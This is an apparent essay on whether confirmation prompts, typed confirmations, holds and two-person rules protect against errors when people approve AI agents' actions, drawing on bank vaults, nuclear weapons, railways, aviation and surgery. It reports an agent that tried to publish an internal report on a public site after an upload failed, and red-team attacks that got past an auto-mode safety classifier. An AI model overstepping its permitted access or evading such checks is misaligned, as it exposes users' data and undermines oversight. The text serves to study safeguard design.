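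Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, using one of four prompt designs. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the harmful requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced that to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps reduced it to 33%. The fourth design combined the facts from the log into one statement of what the action would do, and approval fell to 24%, though this last drop could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the fourth design, and the typical decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33.

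Better information clearly helped these volunteers, which counts against the idea that people don't read. But half of the requests they saw were harmful, and none of them judged more than 12 after practice. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, did worst after 50 prompts, when nearly everything they had seen was routine.

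## The view that a safeguard should not depend on attention

Suppose the finance manager has stopped reading and approves the £48,000 request, which looks like the thirty before it. Many security engineers and bankers design for this case because they expect it to happen eventually, however good the prompt is. They want friction to add a requirement the approver can't satisfy just by clicking yes, such as a fact that must be true, another person who must agree, or a period that must pass. They care little whether it also makes anyone think.

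The idea is much older than AI agents. People have used it to protect shared computers, bank vaults and nuclear weapons from rather different threats.

### Two keys

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is safer than one needing a single key. Once the lock is shut, different people, organisations or programs can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Banks already used the idea for safe-deposit boxes.

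The keys can be any two conditions that must both hold before something happens. For the invoice, one could be the manager's approval and the other a code that the software sends to the supplier's existing phone number. A fraudster whose forged email fools the manager would still have to get hold of the supplier's phone or trick someone at the supplier into reading the code out.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished security from features that only prevent mistakes. Many computers of the time had plenty of these features but nothing to stop a determined user, and the two thought it wrong to claim that such machines offered any security. Similarly, a plain prompt may catch a stray click, but it does nothing to stop a fraudster who has already convinced the manager.

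Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access, by any route. Railway's 48-hour delay did not meet this requirement when it covered the dashboard but not the API. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier permission. A coding agent's user asks for this by choosing to stop further prompts.

They did care about the people using these systems, and wanted protection to be easy enough that users would apply it correctly out of habit. Habit makes a warning less effective, but a lock still works when the person turning the key isn't thinking about burglars.

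### Vaults that nobody could open at night

By about 1870, most burglars could not open a good safe before morning, so they targeted the people who could. *A brief history of the time lock industry* describes robbers kidnapping a bank's owner or staff, taking them to the safe and threatening them until they opened it. In a case Moffett took from the Pinkerton detective agency's archives, five masked men entered the home of John Whittelsey, a bank cashier in Northampton, Massachusetts, around midnight in January 1876. Whittelsey had the keys to the building and the combination to the vault.

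Making a cashier think harder would not help in an armed robbery, because he already knows what he is doing when he opens the vault at gunpoint.

In 1868, the American inventor James Sargent patented a design that put two locks on one set of bolts. The Hagley Museum has the patent model. A bank could set the locks so that either one would open the vault, in case the other broke, or so that two people with different combinations had to open it together. Sargent recommended the second arrangement to banks because burglars sometimes forced the only person with the combination to open the vault.

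His other answer was a time lock, which keeps a safe shut for a set period, such as Friday evening to Monday morning, even if someone has the right key or combination. Time locks existed by 1831, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, bankers were reluctant to install a lock that kept them out too. The kidnappings of the late 1860s changed their minds. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York* dates the first time lock produced on a large commercial scale to 1874.

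If robbers know about the time lock, they have little reason to kidnap the cashier. An override code would give them one, because they could demand the code. A hold on the £48,000 payment has the same weakness if the manager can release the money early, because a fraudster who talked the manager into approving the payment can probably talk them into releasing it.

Time locks also delayed hardly anyone, because they kept vaults shut at night, when banks did little business. A hold on payments during working hours, however, delays every honest supplier as well as the occasional thief.

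### Two people and one weapon

The United States at first kept the nuclear material separate from the rest of each weapon in peacetime. During the 1950s, it moved to weapons with the material sealed inside and kept many of them ready for use within minutes. This meant an accident or a rogue crew could do far more harm. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves.

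The two-person rule was in use by October 1961, the date the National Security Archive gives for *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, by Sandia Corporation, which managed one of the US weapons laboratories. Under the rule, as Sandia described it, no single individual could have access to a weapon. Sandia listed the rule among the defences against human error and called human behaviour the "least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety".

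The same rule also helped against deliberate misuse, but Sandia warned that it might work less well there, since a person or group who wanted to detonate a weapon would try to get round it. Its engineers recommended coded switches inside the weapons, so that a crew without the code could not arm one even if every member agreed to. They also suggested that a code might serve the purpose of the two-person rule where one person operated a weapon alone.

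The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives the rule's purpose as ensuring that a lone individual cannot do anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon, which covers both error and malice. The current instruction (US Air Force, 2020) sets the more modest goal of minimising and detecting opportunities for such acts.

Some of the protection is physical. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes missile silos with two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. For some maintenance work, the Air Force puts two combination locks on a door and forbids anyone from knowing both combinations. The Air Force considers the rule violated as soon as someone has been alone with the chance to tamper, even if they touched nothing.

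But the rule also depends on people paying attention. Each member of the pair must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and stop it. Two people who hold only interim certification can't form a pair. The distance between the keys stops a lone officer from launching a missile, but a partner who isn't watching won't notice if a technician connects the wrong cable.

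### The invoice when nobody reads it

Supporters of this view judge a safeguard by the protection it still gives if the approver clicks without reading. Here is what would happen to the invoice if the manager believed the forged email and hurried through each step.

| Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing |
| Typed confirmation | The manager has copied the fraudster's account number correctly |
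| Read-back | A colleague confirms that the manager's sentence matches the forged request |
| Step-up authentication | An agent without the security key can't approve the payment, but the manager just has |
| Hold | The money stays put for a day, so anyone who discovers the fraud can stop it |
| Two-person rule | The finance director can still refuse |
| Code sent to the supplier's existing phone number | The payment can't leave without the code |

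A hold or a second approver only moves the need for attention to someone else. The code works better, but only because the software checks it. If the firm replaced it with a box marked "I have phoned the supplier", the manager could also tick that without reading it.

This test can be too harsh. A prompt that people read most of the time still fails it, even though a prompt that stopped half of all forged invoices would save a lot of money. The test makes more sense against an attacker who can keep trying until the manager isn't paying attention.

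### Actions that software never approves

Some actions are dangerous enough that a designer may prefer to block them instead of asking the user for approval. Claude Code's auto mode has a category of such actions, which Anthropic calls hard denies. The main example is sending code or secrets outside the user's control. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve these actions, and organisations can add rules that hold even when one of their own users asks for an exception. A user who still wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

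One of Anthropic's own incidents illustrates why a safeguard should not depend on attention. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A tired person might well have approved the upload as routine.

A classifier can block only the banned actions that it detects. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, including attempts to steal data. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to be hard, so these figures don't show how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. A ban is more dependable if the agent lacks the access it would need to break it, as with Replit's live databases.

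A ban on the agent also leaves the person free to make the same error. If the firm never lets an agent change a supplier's bank details, a manager who believes the forged email may change them by hand in the accounts system.

### Cost, shared failures and lost understanding

The obvious objection to these controls is that they are slow and expensive. A second approver takes up another person's time, and a hold can delay an urgent payment. Sandia Corporation admitted that it was fairly easy to make weapons safer by making them less ready for use, but said that greater safety could sometimes make greater readiness acceptable. Similarly, a firm that holds every payment to a new account for a day might let its agent pay existing accounts without approval.

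Emergencies are harder to deal with. The US Air Force allows exceptions to the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security, and requires staff to report any exceptions. A firm will probably want exceptions too, but a fraudster can easily claim that an invoice is urgent. Without exceptions, though, an attacker may be able to use the control to stop legitimate work. Sandia worried that an enemy might use the coded switches to disable American weapons.

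Two safeguards can also fail for the same reason. The chance that a forged invoice gets past both approvers is

P(both miss) = P(manager misses) × P(director misses, given that the manager missed).

Suppose the manager and the director each miss one forgery in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one forgery in a hundred gets past both. But if the agent's misleading summary leads the director to miss half the forgeries the manager missed, one in twenty gets past both. Adding the director then halves the number of successful forgeries, when the firm may have expected a 90% cut.

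Sandia's engineers tried to avoid this problem by requiring at least two independently derived signals to arm a weapon. They still worried about "sneak circuits", in which parts that are safe on their own interact dangerously. An office could create a similar flaw by sending all alerts about held payments to the manager's email account. A fraudster who has broken into that account could approve a payment and then delete the alert.

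The objection that worries me most is that nobody may understand the action. Sandia noted that it was getting harder for any one group to understand a whole weapon system in detail, which made sneak circuits harder to find. In an office, the manager may count on the director to check the invoice while the director assumes the manager already has. Mitchell and colleagues' concern about people losing the skill to oversee agents also applies, since a safeguard that needs no attention gives people little practice at oversight.

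Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on a few mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, could create "false confidence in the system as a whole". To prove a system secure, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. A manager who understands the invoice might notice something no designer thought of, for instance that the supplier finished its work last year.

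The sensible version of this view still leaves room for judgment. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives them a chance to consider whether they need it. They just didn't want everything to depend on what people decided.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions that evidence can help to answer.

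1. Which errors does friction catch? A slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention, such as picking the wrong supplier from a list. A mistake is an error in the intention itself, such as deciding to pay a forged invoice. Those who think friction makes people think expect it to catch some of both. Supporters of the third view doubt that questioning a deceived manager will reveal the deception.

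2. Can any design hold attention for months? If attention always fades, the choice is between asking much less often and using safeguards that don't need it.

3. What does a delay do? It could change the manager's mind, let someone else step in, or just be annoying.

4. What is proof of identity worth when the rightful user has been fooled?

5. How independent are two approvers in practice?

6. How often do people go round the control? Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Those who think friction mainly annoys people would expect stricter controls to push that number up.

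## Why confirmations catch slips but pass mistaken judgments

The finance manager could pay the wrong company by clicking on the request below the one they meant to approve. They might also approve the request they intended but be wrong about who will get the money. A confirmation is much more likely to prevent the first mistake than the second.

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason distinguished slips, such as the misplaced click, from mistakes, such as the misplaced belief. Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) describes a slip in which a driver means to stop at a fish shop but takes the familiar road and ends up at home without any fish. His *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) describes a mistake in which someone calculated the weight of a Boeing 767's fuel in pounds instead of kilograms, which contributed to the plane's emergency landing.

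When asked to confirm an action, a person can compare what is about to happen with what they intended. They may notice a slip because the two differ. If their judgment was mistaken, however, the two match, and they can truthfully answer yes to "Did you mean to do this?" Whoever calculated the fuel would have confirmed the figure because it matched their calculation.

Checking more carefully may not help either. Norman points out that once someone has the wrong goal, every step they take fits it, so checking the steps can make them more confident in the goal.

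### A click that becomes part of the gesture

Plain confirmations don't even catch every slip. Norman describes trying to type a capital W and pressing the keys that close the window instead. He expects a letter on the screen, so the prompt surprises him, and he reads it and cancels. In another case, he wants to close a window of old notes, but a different window is active. This time he expects a prompt about closing, so he accepts it without reading it and loses his work.

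This suggests that a plain prompt tends to catch actions the person never meant to start but miss intended actions applied to the wrong object. This weakness is serious for deletions and payments, because someone who deletes the wrong file usually meant to delete something.

Jef Raskin, who created Apple's original Macintosh project, attributed unread prompts to what he called gestures. Brown University's course notes, *Jef Raskin The Humane Interface*, define a gesture as a series of actions that people complete automatically once they have begun. Deleting a file and answering "yes" are two decisions at first, but after enough repetition they become one gesture. The "yes" can then no longer check the deletion, because the person never stops between them. In List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, Raskin's son Aza describes closing a document and clicking OK as "a single continuous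 gesture".

The click that confirms an action can itself be a slip. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives the example of someone who edits a document for an hour, closes it and, out of habit, clicks "Yes" to closing without saving.

In *The Humane Interface*, Raskin thought that changing the confirmation every time, so that no habit could form, would fail too. The unfamiliar task would "create a new locus of attention", and people absorbed in it might forget to ask whether their original decision was right. Aza Raskin applies this to the game Guild Wars, where players must type a character's name to delete that character. He thinks they concentrate on the typing and not on whether they want to lose the character.

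Both Raskins preferred an undo command. That works well for a deleted email but not for money that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

The programmer Platt goes further in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*. He wants to abolish confirmations altogether, and asks whether anyone has ever been grateful for one and clicked "No". In Norman's capital W example, a user would be grateful. Van Rossum (2005), in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?*, accepts that many confirmations are annoying but sees several arguments against Raskin's view, especially in its extreme form.

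The Raskins also offer too little evidence that typing distracts people. Aza Raskin gives no figures for how many players delete the wrong character after typing its name. In experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, making people type or trace the important text helped them respond to it, even after heavy repetition. Typing probably distracts people when the text is unrelated to the risk and helps when the text contains a clue to it.

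### Typing the name of the target

GitHub, a site that hosts code, uses typed confirmation before it deletes a repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* lists these steps:

1. Open the repository's page and go to its settings.
2. In an area called the "Danger Zone", click to delete the repository.
3. Click again to say that you want to delete it.
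4. Read the warnings and click to say that you understand the effects.
5. Type the repository's name.
6. Click to delete it.

Suppose a developer wants to delete `billing-test` but has `billing-live` open. The first four steps take the same clicks for either repository, so a developer working from habit will complete them without noticing the mistake. At the fifth, they type `billing-test`, the name they have in mind. It doesn't match the open repository's name, so the deletion can't go ahead.

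Typing the repository's name shows which repository the developer has in mind, and the software compares that name with the target, so the developer doesn't have to notice the mistake. Typing "yes" takes slightly more effort than a click but would not have helped, because the developer would give the same answer for either repository.

Requiring developers to type the name works only if they type it from memory. If they copy it from the top of the page, it will always match, and the only protection left is the chance that they notice the word "live" as they type. A designer could hide the name and block pasting, but then people who can't remember the exact name would have to look it up, probably on the page they already have open.

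GitHub asks developers to type a repository's name before deleting it "to verify that you're deleting the correct repository". This doesn't check whether deleting the repository is a good idea. Someone who wrongly believes that nobody uses `billing-live` will still type its name correctly. They might be able to undo the mistake, because GitHub can restore some deleted repositories within 90 days.

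### The Amazon outage

On 28 February 2017, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, was helping to investigate a slow billing system for S3, a storage service that many other companies and AWS services rely on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer was authorised to do the work and was following an established playbook. At 9:37 am, they ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more.

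Some of those servers supported the index that records where every object in the region is stored, and others supported the system that allocates space for new objects. Both systems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 was not working normally again until 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command.

AWS doesn't explain why the engineer entered the wrong input, but its account fits a slip, because the engineer meant to remove only a small number of servers. An "Are you sure?" prompt would probably not have stopped them, since they expected to remove servers. A better prompt might have required them to type how many servers they meant to remove before it displayed the number the command would affect, which would have been different.

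AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. It does not mention adding a confirmation. The capacity check has an advantage over even a well-designed typed confirmation because it doesn't depend on what the engineer intended. It would also stop someone who deliberately chose the larger set of servers, believing they were spare.

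Norman calls this kind of test a sensibility check. In his example, a customer wants to send $1,000 to South Korea, works out that this is about a million won, and types 1,000,000 into the dollar field. The bank's software could compare that amount with the customer's usual payments and query it.

Such checks catch only requests that the software can detect as wrong. An engineer might remove the wrong three servers and still leave capacity well above the minimum. A £48,000 payment may be normal for the finance manager's supplier, even if the account it goes to belongs to someone else.

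### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the public a false warning of a ballistic missile attack. MPR News' *Hawaii worker thought missile alert real* (2018) reports what investigators from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found. At 8:05 that morning, the night-shift supervisor began an unannounced drill by phoning the day-shift officers. The drill message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill". One officer believed the emergency was real, chose the live alert and confirmed it.

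Next TV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack Of Safeguards Led to False Alarm* reports that investigators at first left open the possibility that the officer knew it was a drill and sent the alert by accident, which would have been a slip. The final report, as summarised in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, describes the officer as believing the threat was real.

The FCC blamed the false missile alarm on "a combination of human error and inadequate safeguards". According to TV Technology's *Human Error, Poor Safeguards Contribute to False Missile Alarm, FCC Finds*, the weak safeguards included using the same log-in for tests and live alerts, and a confirmation with no special wording to emphasise that an alert would be live.

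Those faults could easily have led an officer to send a live alert when they meant to send a test. But special wording would not have stopped an officer who believed a missile was coming, because "This will send a LIVE alert" describes exactly what that officer wanted to do. Having to type "live missile alert" would only have delayed a warning that the officer thought would save lives.

The officer needed evidence about the missile from a source other than the phone call, and rewording the confirmation prompt could not have supplied it. Hawaii later required a second person to take part in sending an alert. The agency also had no plan for withdrawing a false alert. Staff realised the error very quickly but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system.

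### When the request comes from an agent

The manager who believes a forged email is in much the same position as the officer in Hawaii. False information has led both of them to intend the wrong action, and the prompt only checks that they intend it.

Agents add a further difficulty because their slips can become the approver's mistakes. Suppose an agent should pay Harlow Electrical but picks Harlow Electronics from the list of suppliers. If the manager approving the payment had clicked the wrong name, it would have been an ordinary slip. But the manager receives a complete request to pay Harlow Electronics, with the right amount and a plausible reason. If they accept that this is the right supplier, they now intend to pay the wrong company and will confirm the payment if asked.

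Whether typing the name helps here depends on what the manager knew before the request arrived. If they had asked the agent ten minutes earlier to pay Harlow Electrical, and now had to type the payee from memory, the names would differ and the payment would stop. The same check would have worked for the user in Anthropic's log who asked an agent to cancel "my job", because that user knew which job was theirs.

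An agent that works through an inbox can raise requests that nobody had in mind. If a manager has to confirm a request by retyping the supplier's name, and the name appears only in that request, retyping it copies any error the agent made. Long coding tasks have the same problem, because a user who asks an agent to fix a bug may never have thought about the table that the agent is about to delete forty steps later.

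Approvers may also know less about the work than people who type their own commands. Norman says experts are more prone to slips, because they act without thinking about each step, while novices are more prone to mistakes. Typed confirmation therefore suits an experienced developer clearing out old repositories. But agents let people do things they couldn't do themselves, and someone who has never managed a database may correctly type a table's name without knowing what deleting it will break.

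### The invoice and the number on file

Say the supplier's real account ends in 2096 and the account in the forged email ends in 4471. A manager who copies the last four digits from the agent's request will type 4471, and the payment will go through.

Typing the digits at least makes the manager look at them. But 4471 looks no more suspicious than 2096, so the manager will notice the change only if they remember the old account. A developer typing the repository name `billing-live`, by contrast, might stop at the word "live".

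Now suppose the prompt hides the new number and the manager has to enter the supplier's account from the firm's own records. They type 2096, which doesn't match the request, so the payment stops even though the manager still believes the email.

The mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a supplier that really had changed banks would produce the same one. The new account number needs to be confirmed through a source the fraudster doesn't control. The manager could call the supplier on the phone number already on file, ask for the account details, and type in what they hear.

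The table compares three designs, assuming that the manager follows the instructions.

| What went wrong | Typing "yes" | Copying from the request | Entering details from an independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager opened the wrong request | Payment goes through | Manager may notice | Payment stops |
| The agent picked a supplier with a similar name | Payment goes through | Manager may notice | Payment stops |
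| A forged email gave a new account | Payment goes through | Payment goes through | Payment stops |
| The real supplier billed for work it never did | Payment goes through | Payment goes through | Payment goes through |

The independent record can also fail if it changes before the check. In this case the agent has asked both to change the supplier's bank details and to pay the invoice. If the manager approves the change first, the firm's record will already show 4471 when they look it up, and the payment will pass. The check has to come before the change, or use a copy of the record that the agent can't edit.

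A busy manager might also skip the phone call and take the number from the forged email. The software would receive the same four digits either way, so it couldn't detect the skipped call.

If the firm already holds the record electronically, a program can compare the two account numbers without getting tired, and nobody needs to type anything. Norman describes a similar check in hospitals, where nurses scan the drug's label and the patient's wrist tag to make sure they are giving the drug to the right person. This adds only slightly to their work. Having the manager type the number makes sense when the evidence is outside the firm's software, as with a phone call.

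### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test three predictions that follow from this reasoning. Approvers who copy the target from an agent's request should catch few errors of any kind. Those who enter it from memory should catch an agent that has picked the wrong target for a task they set, but not when false evidence has deceived them. Only checking the target against an independent record should help in both cases.

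A good experiment would have people supervise an agent on realistic work and randomly assign each person one of three confirmation prompts: a plain one, one that makes them copy the target, or one that makes them enter the target from an independent record before they see the request. Each person would get one harmful request after at least 50 sound ones. For half the people, the agent would have picked the wrong target itself, and for the other half, the wrong target would have come from a forged document. The researchers would also need to record how many sound requests people refused, how long they took, and how often they pasted the answer or switched the prompts off. A separate group could enter the target from memory for tasks they had set themselves.

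Nobody seems to have run such an experiment in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's testers saw only plain prompts. Hossain and colleagues changed the information in the prompt, not what people had to type. Ghosh and colleagues asked participants questions about an AI's plan but didn't require them to identify the target of an action.

An experiment testing three prompts on two kinds of error would need about 810 people, fewer than the 1,053 testers Anthropic hired. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a new prompt doubled that rate, about 135 people in each of the six groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

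## Whether speaking, pointing and reading back keep attention on the action

A train driver who passes the same green signals every day has much the same problem as the finance manager, because nearly every check finds nothing wrong. Japanese railways deal with this by requiring drivers to point and speak as well as look during each check.

### Pointing and calling

In an example from Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right*, a train driver checks the speed by pointing at the speedometer and saying, "Speed check, 80." At a signal, the driver looks at it, points, says aloud what it shows, and only then acts.

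Japan's health and labour ministry (MHLW) teaches a fuller version to staff in care facilities. Staff look at the thing they are checking, point at it with an outstretched arm while naming it, and draw the hand back to the ear while they consider whether it is really all right. Then they swing the hand down and call "Yoshi!" ("Good!"). They make a judgment only while the hand is at the ear, and the other steps help make sure they are judging the right thing.

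Steam locomotive drivers and their assistants used to call out signals to each other. Manuals for train crews included this practice from the 1910s, according to Nippon.com's *Pointing and Calling*, and pointing followed in the late 1920s. A driver who works alone today has no second person there who might disagree. The former conductor who wrote the article once skipped the call and signalled departure a minute early, but the driver noticed and waited.

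In 1994, the Railway Technical Research Institute had volunteers press buttons in a simple task and counted the wrong presses.

| What volunteers did first | Wrong presses per 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 |
| Called only | 1.0 |
| Pointed only | 0.75 |
| Pointed and called | 0.38 |

Pointing and calling together cut errors by 84%, leaving 16%. Calling alone left 42% and pointing alone left 32%, so the combination would leave about 13% if the two worked independently. The actual figure is close to that, so each seems to reduce errors further when added to the other.

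A 1965 experiment also found that pointing and calling reduced errors when people responded to one of five visual signals. *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) built on that design and found the same effect, even when a misleading signal had prompted the response.

Pressing the wrong button in a task like this is usually a slip. The experiments provide little evidence about mistakes, because the volunteers weren't given false information. If a fault turned a signal green, a driver would point at it, call "green" and drive on.

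The best-known result from working railways comes from New York, where subway conductors have pointed since 1996. A spokeswoman for the transit authority said that incidents of wrongly positioned trains fell by 57% within two years. The figure is a before-and-after comparison from the organisation that made the change, so other improvements may account for some of the fall. But the New York procedure is cleverly designed to check the train's position. Before opening the doors, the conductor must point at a striped board on the platform, which is opposite the conductor's window only if the train has stopped in the right place. A conductor who can't see the board must keep the doors shut.

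### Looking without noticing

Pointing seems to work partly by moving the eyes. In *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007), 20 students compared two shapes that appeared one after the other. Students who pointed at the shapes looked directly at the first one in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for students who didn't point, and their eyes stayed on it longer. The students who pointed were no more accurate, but Haga had deliberately made the task easy enough to do without looking carefully.

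On the last trial, the first shape was a triangle with a gap at one corner. Haga expected the students who pointed to notice the gap more often, but only three out of ten did, compared with two out of ten in the other group. Twenty students are too few to show whether pointing helps. Still, the changed account number on the invoice may be as easy to overlook as the gap.

In other experiments, the benefit of pointing depended on the task. Mitobe and Higuchi (2016), in *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*, had 16 people search four drug names for a target as quickly and accurately as they could. Pointing reduced errors only when the display contained a single name similar to the target. Masuda, Shigemori and colleagues asked people to count dots, and pointing helped only when the dots were far apart. If pointing worked by focusing the eyes, it should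 have helped more with crowded dots. Masuda and colleagues suggest that it may help people remember where they have already counted.

Pointing and calling can speed up responses without reducing errors. In *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*, Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) gave 20 people three rules for judging pairs of digits. When the rule kept changing, pointing at the cue and calling it out helped people respond faster once the digits appeared, but the number of errors stayed about the same.

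The gesture also takes time. Shinohara and colleagues warn that people who must point at a great many signals can become overloaded, tired and more likely to make errors from hurrying. In an experiment reported in *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響* (Kajita, 2017), pointing and calling still reduced errors under time pressure, although part of the task may have favoured people who pointed. A second experiment suggested that people in a hurry may cut the gestures short, as a manager with thirty requests to clear probably would.

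Takahashi and Haga, in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, relay a criticism of the early experiments from researchers who studied industrial plants. Workers there may point and call when they read a work order, when they face the control, or after they have operated it, but the early experiments support only the last two uses. A manager reading an agent's request is like a worker reading a work order. Takahashi and Haga tested whether pointing and calling helps people remember an order, but a manager needs to know whether the order is right.

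### Read-back and the person who listens

Unlike a lone train driver, a pilot has someone listening for mistakes. When an air traffic controller gives an instruction, such as a new heading, the pilot repeats the key parts and the controller listens for any difference. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, call a wrong repetition a read-back error, and a controller's failure to correct it a hear-back error.

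Researchers have counted both in recordings of ordinary American air traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers aircraft flying between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covers airport towers, and *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers arrivals and departures in the airspace around airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers traffic between airports again.

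| Recordings | Wrong read-backs | Share of those that controllers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Between airports (Cardosi, 1993) | 27, or 0.8% of clearances | 11% |
| Towers (Cardosi, 1994) | 19, or under 1% of read-backs | 37% |
| Around airports (Cardosi and colleagues, 1996) | About 1% of read-backs | 40% |
| Between airports (Lennertz and colleagues, 2017) | 9, or 0.8% of clearances and instructions | 22% |

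The numbers of errors are small. In the Kansas City recordings, controllers missed two errors out of nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of the airspace around airports with far worse results, in which 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers missed 92% of those. Its different methods may explain the gap.

Even so, controllers caught most of the wrong read-backs in all four sets of recordings, while Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. The tasks are very different, but one clear advantage for controllers is that they know what the pilot should be saying, because they said it themselves a few seconds earlier.

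Errors were more common with longer instructions. In Cardosi's 1993 recordings, the error rate doubled from 0.7% for clearances with three pieces of information to 1.4% for those with four. Clearances with five or more made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors.

Pilots also skip the procedure. They gave a full read-back to only 60% of the messages that Cardosi and colleagues examined. On busy frequencies they may just answer "roger", which gives the controller nothing to compare with the original message.

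A missed read-back error rarely leads to an accident. Chen and colleagues estimate that airport towers have one runway incursion (an unauthorised aircraft on a runway) for every 163,000 read-back errors that controllers miss. A pilot who misspeaks may still do the right thing, and controllers keep watching the aircraft, whereas few firms monitor a payment that closely after sending it.

Aviation has also looked for ways to do without read-back. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to start sending some routine instructions as text in Kansas City's airspace in 2019. Lennertz and colleagues point out that text avoids read-back and hear-back errors, and that some systems let the pilot load the instruction by pressing one or two buttons. The controller can still send the wrong instruction, and the pilot can still misread it. But if software can transfer a number without changing it,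 having a person repeat it adds a chance of error.

Chen and colleagues designed software that compares the pilot's readback with the controller's instruction and alerts the controller to a mismatch. But pilots often reorder or leave out words without causing confusion, so a strict comparison would raise constant false alarms.

Language models can handle some of this variation. In one example from *SCOPE* (2026), a pilot repeated "heading 330" as "30". A separate component passed the read-back, but the language model caught the error. In another, the language model correctly accepted a read-back worded differently from the instruction. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) compares the call sign, command and number in each message, and gives an example in which this comparison caught a wrong read-back. These examples don't show how often the software fails. An earlier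 detector described in *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) caught 81% of read-back errors in real recordings.

### The surgical checklist

Surgical teams also use a spoken check, but its results are much less certain. Under the World Health Organization's checklist, the team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. In the pause before incision, they confirm aloud who the patient is, what the operation is and where on the body they will do it.

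*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7%. But the study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group. Staff also knew researchers were watching and might have taken more care for that reason alone.

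*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), a later and larger study, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results for deaths were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. The checklists may therefore have reduced deaths modestly in Ontario, but almost certainly by much less than the near-halving at the eight hospitals.

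Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum*, that the Ontario teams had probably not really used the checklist. The figure showing its use in more than 90% of operations came from the hospitals themselves.

Such records can be badly wrong. For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital. The records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision check every time, but no team completed all of it, and teams carried out an average of 4 of the 13 items.

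Leape's explanation is plausible, but it could be used to explain away almost any disappointing result. It also gives a firm little reason to expect that making its managers follow a checklist will work. If ordinary hospitals that have to use one often just tick the boxes, an ordinary finance department may well do the same.

Pointing-and-calling can lapse in the same way. For the master's thesis *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について* (2021), Hamaguchi spent a day observing a construction site in Osaka. The workers did 70 tasks that required pointing and calling, and Hamaguchi never saw them do it. An observer can at least tell when pointing and calling is missing, whereas a ticked box looks the same whether or not anyone did the check.

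*Intraoperative Time-Out to Promote the Implementation of the Critical View of Safety* (2021) examined videos of 343 gallbladder removals. Under its "5-second rule", surgeons paused before clipping or cutting a duct or artery and pointed out to their assistant the signs that they had identified the anatomy correctly. This would be harder to do without looking than answering "yes" to a checklist question.

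### Reading back an invoice

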